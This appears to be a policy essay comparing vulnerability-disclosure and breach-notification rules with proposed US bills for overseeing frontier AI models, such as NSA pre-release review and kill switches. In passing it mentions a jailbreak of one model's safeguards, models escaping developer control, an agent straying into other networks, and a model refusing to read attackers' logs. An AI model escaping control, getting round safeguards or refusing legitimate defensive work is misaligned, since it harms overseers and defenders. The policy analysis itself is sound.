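China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw. As written, much of this resembles the ordinary practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

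Cary and Del Rosso used published rules and membership lists to trace who else reads the report. The ministry shares reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with the national emergency-response centre, whose database has outside partners. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that has been linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. Few makers can write, test and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the state's hackers may learn of the flaw while every user is still exposed.

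The rule also affects people who would rather tell the software's maker first. In December 2021 Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not told the government about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library. A Chinese engineer who finds a flaw in foreign software now has reason to consider telling the ministry before the maintainer.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-day exploits, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took that report as a sign that fears about the rule had come true, but added no count of its own. Cary and Del Rosso are more careful, because less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. China also had two other supplies of flaws, and either could explain the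 rise that Microsoft saw. It barred its researchers from foreign hacking contests in 2017, and the Ministry of State Security runs a separate database to which 151 security companies contribute at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

The evidence that the pipeline exists is stronger than the evidence of its effect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, states outright in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Chinese defenders may also have lost information about flaws. The emergency-response centre published fewer flaws in its database after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think it was probably waiting for patches.

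The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report flaws to public bodies, and critics raised the Chinese example while legislators were drafting it. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital components have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

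The European reporting duty is much narrower than the Chinese one. It covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so the state learns nothing that attackers don't know. A breach of the reporting system could still spread that knowledge from one group of attackers to many. By early December the duty had applied for less than three months, too short a time to tell whether it speeds up patches or mainly takes engineers away from writing them.

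### Deadlines for repairs

CISA took a more direct approach in November 2021. It launched a public catalogue of exploited flaws and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for a recent flaw. The newer directive can give them as little as three days. This kind of rule shortens R without taking away anyone's tools.

CISA says that agencies repair listed flaws faster than other flaws. The deadline could explain this, but so could the list itself, since any sensible administrator would start with flaws that attackers are using. A better test would compare how quickly agencies and private organisations repair the same flaw after it is listed. Private organisations get the same warning but don't have to meet the deadline, so the difference in speed would be closer to the deadline's effect, although agencies may also have different staff and systems.

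Repairs of listed flaws have slowed overall, as Aspen Digital's figures showed, but they might have slowed even more without the duty, because there are so many more patches to install.

According to a joint advisory from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, reported by Lawfare, attackers first used the majority of 2023's most frequently exploited flaws as zero-days. Patching deadlines cannot prevent those first attacks, but they can stop later ones.

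### Telling people about breaches

The best statistics are on breach notification laws, because American states adopted them at different times. California's took effect in 2003, 45 states had one by the end of 2009, and all 50 did by 2018. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned, who can then watch their accounts or block new credit in their names. The cost and embarrassment of notifying people should also push companies to protect data better.

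Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission in states with and without a law from 2002 to 2009. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues sets out the method. It has 800 observations, one for each of the 50 states in each of 16 half-years, and fits an equation that in simplified form is:

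log(thefts) = effect of the law + state effect + period effect + other factors

The state effect controls for lasting differences between states, such as California's larger population, and the period effect controls for changes that hit the whole country at once. The estimate then compares the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change in states that had not.

The estimate grew as the researchers collected more data. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported their first result, an average fall of 2 per cent. That result was not statistically significant, and a trade newspaper announced that the laws did not work. Shostack, in *Please read more carefully*, objected that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence that there is none, and that the data might not be good enough. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, covered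 about 20 years of these laws and estimated the effect of particular clauses. He compared each state that adopted a clause with a weighted mix of other states.

| Source | What it tested | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues, first version | Any notification law, to 2007 | 2 per cent lower, not significant |
| Romanosky and colleagues, later draft | Any notification law, to 2009 | 5.7 per cent lower (range 1.7 to 9.8) |
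| Romanosky and colleagues, published | Any notification law, to 2009 | 6.1 per cent lower |
| Kesari | Basic duty to notify, or a right to sue | 3 to 5 per cent lower |
| Kesari | Duty to tell state regulators | About 10 per cent lower |
| Kesari | Duty that covers encrypted data | About 10 per cent lower |
| Kesari | Duty that covers low-risk breaches | About 5 per cent higher |

Romanosky and colleagues describe the published 6.1 per cent as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the equation in their draft uses all reported identity theft, including theft that began with a stolen wallet. They say breaches cause up to 35 per cent of cases with a known source. If that share holds for all cases, breach-related theft would have to fall by about 17 per cent to bring the total down by 6.1 per cent. That is a large effect to expect from notification letters, given that 44 per cent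 of identity theft victims in one survey they cite had ignored them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than one in ten of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Better security at companies and chance may each explain some of the fall.

Researchers who counted breaches instead of identity theft found no drop in their number or size after states passed these laws, and no lasting drop in misuse of the data. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because the laws force companies to reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the count can rise or stay flat even if security improves. Increased disclosure doesn't explain the finding on misuse as easily. The studies make a modest benefit plausible but not certain.

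The differences Kesari found between clauses may be more useful than the average effect. Telling a regulator, who can investigate and recover money for victims, appears to help more than telling only the public. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) also suggests that companies may need oversight to comply. Forcing companies to announce breaches they judge harmless seems to make things worse, possibly because people stop reading the notification letters. Maintainers who get thousands of low-value bug reports face a similar problem.

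### Do limits hurt defenders while duties help them?

In these cases, limits on tools and information seem at first to have hurt defenders, while duties to repair and disclose seem to have helped them. The export rules, the Wassenaar controls and the loss of WHOIS records all deprived defenders of tools or information. CISA's deadlines and the notification laws probably did some good without taking anything from defenders.

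China's rule is an exception to the pattern, because it requires disclosure but probably helped attackers. The duty to announce low-risk breaches is another, if Kesari is right. Some limits are also exceptions, because they protect defenders. Researchers routinely keep the details of a flaw from the public until the maker has a patch, which makes most defenders safer. After Logjam, the major browser makers refused connections with very short keys. That limited which sites people could visit, but it stopped attackers from forcing a weak key on users.

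The cases are better explained by who can act first on a tool or a piece of information. Wassenaar delayed messages to software makers, the only people who could write the patch, and the 2017 exemptions let those messages through again. CISA's list reaches the people who run the vulnerable machines. China's rule informs an intelligence service of a flaw while the maker is still fixing it. A short embargo on a flaw's details helps because the maker already has them and most attackers do not.

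Even this version rests on a biased sample. Researchers study rules whose effects they can count, such as weak keys or complaints to a government agency, and specialists remember the rules that annoyed them. A spyware company that gave up a sale because of Wassenaar would appear in none of these studies. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that badly aimed limits hurt defenders than that limits do not hinder attackers. The gains from duties are also modest, at around 10 per cent for the best clauses Kesari tested.

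### How AI models differ

Encryption mostly protects its users, so a rule that weakens it hurts defenders almost by definition. A frontier model can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so restricting it can delay attackers too. People who cite the export rules against every restriction on AI overlook this difference. Exploits are a closer parallel because they also serve both sides. The Wassenaar members responded to that problem by exempting particular uses while keeping the controls. But officials could recognise an exempt message by its purpose and recipient, while a classifier usually has access only to the text of a request.

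Restrictions on hosted models are also easier to reverse than export rules on cryptography were. Export-grade options survived on millions of servers because each operator had to switch them off. Fable 5 was back on sale the day after the June order ended, and Anthropic could loosen its stricter classifier for every customer at once. Bhargavan, who discovered FREAK, warned that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later". His warning applies more to rules that change many independently run systems than to rules about one company's service.

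The Chinese case becomes more relevant when a government tests models, because an agency with early access to a frontier model can use it to look for thousands of flaws, while a report to the ministry in Beijing describes only one. The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to tell makers about flaws its agencies find, and it generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. Because the American framework for reviewing models is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether flaws that the NSA finds with a covered model go through that procedure. If they do, the review could lead to earlier repairs. If the agency keeps them secret, the review would share the main fault of the Chinese rule, although American law does not make companies report every flaw to the state.

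The June suspension lasted only 18 days, which makes the comparison harder still. Romanosky and colleagues had data from 50 states over eight years, yet their estimate moved from 2 per cent to 6.1 per cent. Even with perfect records of attacks and repairs, an effect of a few per cent over 18 days would be almost impossible to separate from ordinary variation.

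## Which forms of stronger oversight would cost defenders least?

After the June suspension and the summer's breaches, members of Congress proposed writing the government's power over frontier models into law. Five of their bills would let federal officials stop a release or shut down a running system. How much each bill would hinder defenders depends on how long a review can last, what happens if officials miss a deadline, whether they can order something milder than a shutdown, who can overrule them, and who may use the model in the meantime.

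### The bills and their prospects

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues compare both with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

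Trahan has since reworked it. She published a summary of her changes on 19 November, but a week later there was still no new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The FRONTIER details below come from the July text unless otherwise stated.

The other two bills are in House committees. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

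| Bill | Who tests | What officials could stop | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any release without approval | Approval comes before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations that the government licenses | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yearly audits |
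| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, with a possible 30 more, then release by default |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, as the bill is about shutdown | A running system, after a serious incident | Incident report within 15 days |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then, and that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*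 (2026) expects bipartisan interest to create openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### One model under the American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act has the clearest timetable. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

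Suppose a developer hands over a finished model on day 0. As in the earlier invented example, attackers will get the same capability on day 150 from a source that the rule can't reach, and defenders need 90 days for repairs.

| Course of the review | Defenders get the model | Repairs finish | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA finishes on day 30 and asks for nothing | Day 30 | Day 120 | 0 |
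| NSA takes the extension and asks for nothing | Day 60 | Day 150 | 0 |
| NSA takes the extension, and its changes take 15 days | Day 75 | Day 165 | 15 |
| The same, but the changes need a second 30-day review | Day 105 | Day 195 | 45 |

The extension uses up all the defenders' spare time, so any further delay exposes them. The 60-day limit applies to the NSA's review but not to the changes it recommends, so a demanding recommendation could delay a model for longer than the review. The scenario in the last row is possible because the bill also requires a review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. If officials counted a retrained safeguard as a substantial modification, a developer that fixed a jailbreak would have to wait for another review before giving customers the fix. Congress could avoid this by exempting changes that only tighten safeguards.

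Release by default protects defenders from a slow or understaffed agency. But the models that take longest to test, which may be the most dangerous, are also the most likely to be released before their review is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about CAISI, that a requirement to test before release binds only as far as the testers can keep up. It puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year (an invented figure), the 30 reviews would take 900 days of work at 30 days each, but two teams could supply only 730. The shortfall is nearly six reviews a year, each of which would end in an extension or a release by default.

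An agency that expects to miss its deadline might also send the developer a long list of cautious recommendations on the last day, to avoid blame for an unreviewed release. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would be worse for defenders, because a backlog would hold models back indefinitely. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could have that effect unless the final law treats a missed deadline as approval. Congress could also give vetted defenders access to the model when the deadline passes and release it to the public somewhat later.

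### Who could use the model during the review?

If partners got the model on day 0, they would finish their repairs on day 90 in every row of the table. Giving defenders access during the review would therefore save them more time than any other feature a review could have. Neither MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the other three bills mentions a right to such access. The voluntary framework already in force doesn't offer it either.

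The cost to defenders may depend on how a law defines "deploy." In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), to deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that uses a new model to look for flaws in its own software is evaluating the software rather than the model, so giving it access would probably count as deployment. This does little harm under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't require approval for each release, but in a bill that did, the same definition would shut out early partners like the bank until the review ended. A one-line exception for vetted defenders who work on their own systems would solve this.

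Partners given access during a review would be using a model whose dangers nobody had finished measuring, and someone could steal their access. But Anthropic's first Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview under similar conditions. Limiting access to a small first group, in environments the developer monitors, would keep most of the benefit if the group included the largest software makers.

Lawmakers can also impose a delay that leaves defenders' access to a new model intact. Common Dreams reports that Amodei, in his proposals of 30 November, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Defenders could use the new model during the wait. They would get the successor later, but they would have more time to work with the current model first.

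The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. The limits would apply only to American companies. If they halved those companies' pace for ten months, a foreign rival that started five months behind and kept its own pace would catch up. The rival might slow down too if it distils American models, but American defenders could still lose part of their lead, even if no official blocked a release.

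### Criteria that people can read

The FRONTIER Act is the strongest of the five on published criteria, at least in its July version. Its regulations would have to go through ordinary public notice and comment, and its text sets out the thresholds for coverage. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A "very large" developer, which must submit to assessment by a licensed organisation, has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. A company can work out whether it is covered, which it can't do under the NSA's classified threshold.

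Under the bill, assessors must also count what defenders gain. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An assessor could therefore weigh the repairs that a bug-finding model makes possible against the attacks it might enable. But the government could revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to be too dangerous, and the listed grounds for revocation don't include being too strict. Domain registrars had the same incentive to be overcautious under the GDPR, and they hid more registration data than the law required.

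The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as evading its developer's control or giving help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available". If help from an open-weight model counts as publicly available, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 in June would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition, because Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. But another clause excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, and Kimi is a foundation model. Congress should settle which reading it means, because whether restrictions hold back attackers depends on what they can get elsewhere.

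Another clause in the federal bill would place no burden on defenders. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have met the federal definition.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

The June order went far beyond the problem officials cited. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's security requests to an older model while the two sides examined the evidence, without affecting the partners or any other use.

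Some of the bills would allow that kind of order. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary "suspend or restrict" development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown instead of a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day, 20 times SB 53's maximum for an entire violation.

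The Kill Switch Act would hardly affect defenders, partly because it would cover few incidents and systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this revenue requirement excludes every new model in its first months on sale, including Fable 5 in June.

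The SAFE AI Act has a different problem with timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the standards and testing behind those orders would not be in place until mid-2028. Until then, defenders would face something close to the conditions of June 2026, though on firmer legal ground. Hashim and colleagues criticise the wait because AI advances so fast. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, models in mid-2028 would handle tasks about 14 times as long as the ones models could handle at the time of the vote.

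Once the SAFE AI Act's testing was running, though, it could slow defenders less than an inspection at the end. Evaluators who work inside the company can start before the model is finished, so their tests can overlap with the developer's own preparations. They could also have looked into the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May.

The bill would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give developers a reason to improve containment and monitoring first, whereas liability for what customers do with a model pushes developers to refuse more requests. The rule would still hinder defenders somewhat, since a developer that must pay when a customer's security agent strays into another company's network might limit such agents for everybody.

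### An appeal to a judge

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government halt a model only with a court order, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. The risk would have to be on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

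Anthropic was the target of the June order, so it has an interest in making another one harder to issue. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right, because officials can now act by sending a letter on a Friday afternoon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

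Judicial review would help defenders because someone outside the dispute would ask for evidence. Requiring a court order before any action could be too slow if a model were already attacking hospitals. Congress could instead let officials act at once, but make their order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the June suspension on Monday 15 June, when defenders had been without the models for three days. Defenders ended up waiting at least 14 days.

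A judge would also have forced officials to choose among the reasons they gave for the suspension. Citing "national security" or "cybersecurity" does not explain why a suspension is justified, so a statute could require officials to state, in a classified annex if necessary, which capability worries them, who else already has it, and why a milder measure would fail.

### The NSA's two jobs

Gottheimer wants the NSA to do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The agency has spent decades finding and using software flaws, so it can probably judge what a skilled attacker would gain from a model better than any civilian body. It also knows which flaws foreign states are looking for.

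An agency that collects intelligence by breaking into foreign systems relies on flaws that nobody has repaired. If it tests a powerful AI bug-finder, it will find flaws in widely used software that defenders would like to fix but its own hackers might like to leave unrepaired.

The United States settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw submits it and recommends disclosing or withholding it. Other agencies have about a week to say whether they have an interest. If they disagree, the case goes to a board that normally meets monthly. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs it, and the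 NSA provides its secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether a patch is feasible and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work. After a decision to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. The board reviews withheld flaws each year.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it. But it allows agreements with companies and foreign partners to limit what the government may disclose, and a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer might be one of them.

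The NSA's handling of EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, shows the risk of late disclosure. The Washington Post reported that the agency used the exploit for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to unpatched machines and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NSA warned Microsoft before the leak, but hospitals had only two months to install a patch that could have been available years earlier.

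The process was also built to handle few flaws. The government disclosed 39 in 2023, according to its first public count, but did not say how many it kept secret. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. A monthly meeting can't review that many one at a time, and flaws left in a backlog would in effect be withheld.

Congress could use the American AI Security Act to require the NSA to send every serious flaw it finds during a review to the software's maker within a few days, unless a senior official outside the agency approves an exception. The NSA would also have to publish yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and withheld. These requirements would help makers fix flaws early and keep the review from resembling China's reporting rule. The agency would lose some exploits, which matters if it would have used them against people who attack hospitals.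 The FRONTIER Act does not address any of this, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### A new agency, or several?

Rasser would have Congress create an AI security review agency with legal powers designed for emergencies, safeguards against capture and enough money. People usually object that industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the June order was already a case of capture, because one company's unvalidated claims about a rival's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He adds that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and that a senior Pentagon official had publicly insulted Amodei. His argument doesn't depend on the June order being retaliation, but a fixed procedure that treats every developer alike would make retaliation easier to recognize.

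Rasser's plan includes mutual recognition with allies. If Britain and the United States each held a model for 30 days, one after the other, British defenders could wait 60 days. Mutual recognition would cut that to 30 days and let the two countries' testers divide the work.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone argues, because the security risks are real and the companies depend on the state's goodwill. He worries more that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, who could then use AI itself to monitor chips and software and keep everyone else from catching up. He wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

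Leicht's forecast is hard to reconcile with the spread of open-weight models so far, but he thinks control over chips could change that. If he is right, a lockdown could hold attackers back for a long time, but small defenders would depend on officials for every tool. If he is wrong, the lockdown would mostly restrict people who obey the law. Dividing the power to approve access among different offices makes sense in either case, because a hospital turned away by one could go to another.

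Dividing the work among agencies can slow it down, though. Three agencies that each take 15 days need 45 days if they work one after another, but only 15 if they work at the same time. The NSA could measure what a model can do while CISA chooses which defenders get early access and the Commerce Department decides on any restriction. A court would get involved only if somebody challenged the result. The American AI Security Act has the Commerce Department write the rules but makes release depend mainly on the NSA's recommendations, which leaves much of the power with the agency that has the conflict of interest.

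In July the administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That authority is a private body that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. A similar body for AI could pay enough to attract good testers, but the largest developers would influence its rules, and small defenders would need board seats to have any say over access.

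### The case for waiting

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. His caution has some merit for rules that hold back models, because a law written before anyone has published review dates and repair counts could lock in the wrong holding period for years. Congress could order the agencies to publish both now, and make any compulsory hold expire after two years unless it votes to renew it.

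There is less reason to delay measures that take nothing from defenders. Gottheimer and Lawler have also announced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. An organisation that followed it would be better able to notice an intruder like the one at Hugging Face. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly 3 per cent more than this year, with over $60 million to fill critical posts and a cybersecurity adviser for every state.

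Another of Gottheimer's bills would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Agencies have sound security reasons to be cautious with these models, but if an American model refused to read an attacker's logs, a federal response team could not switch to a Chinese one, as Hugging Face did in July. The bill would hinder defenders less if it let agencies run a tested copy on an isolated machine during an emergency.
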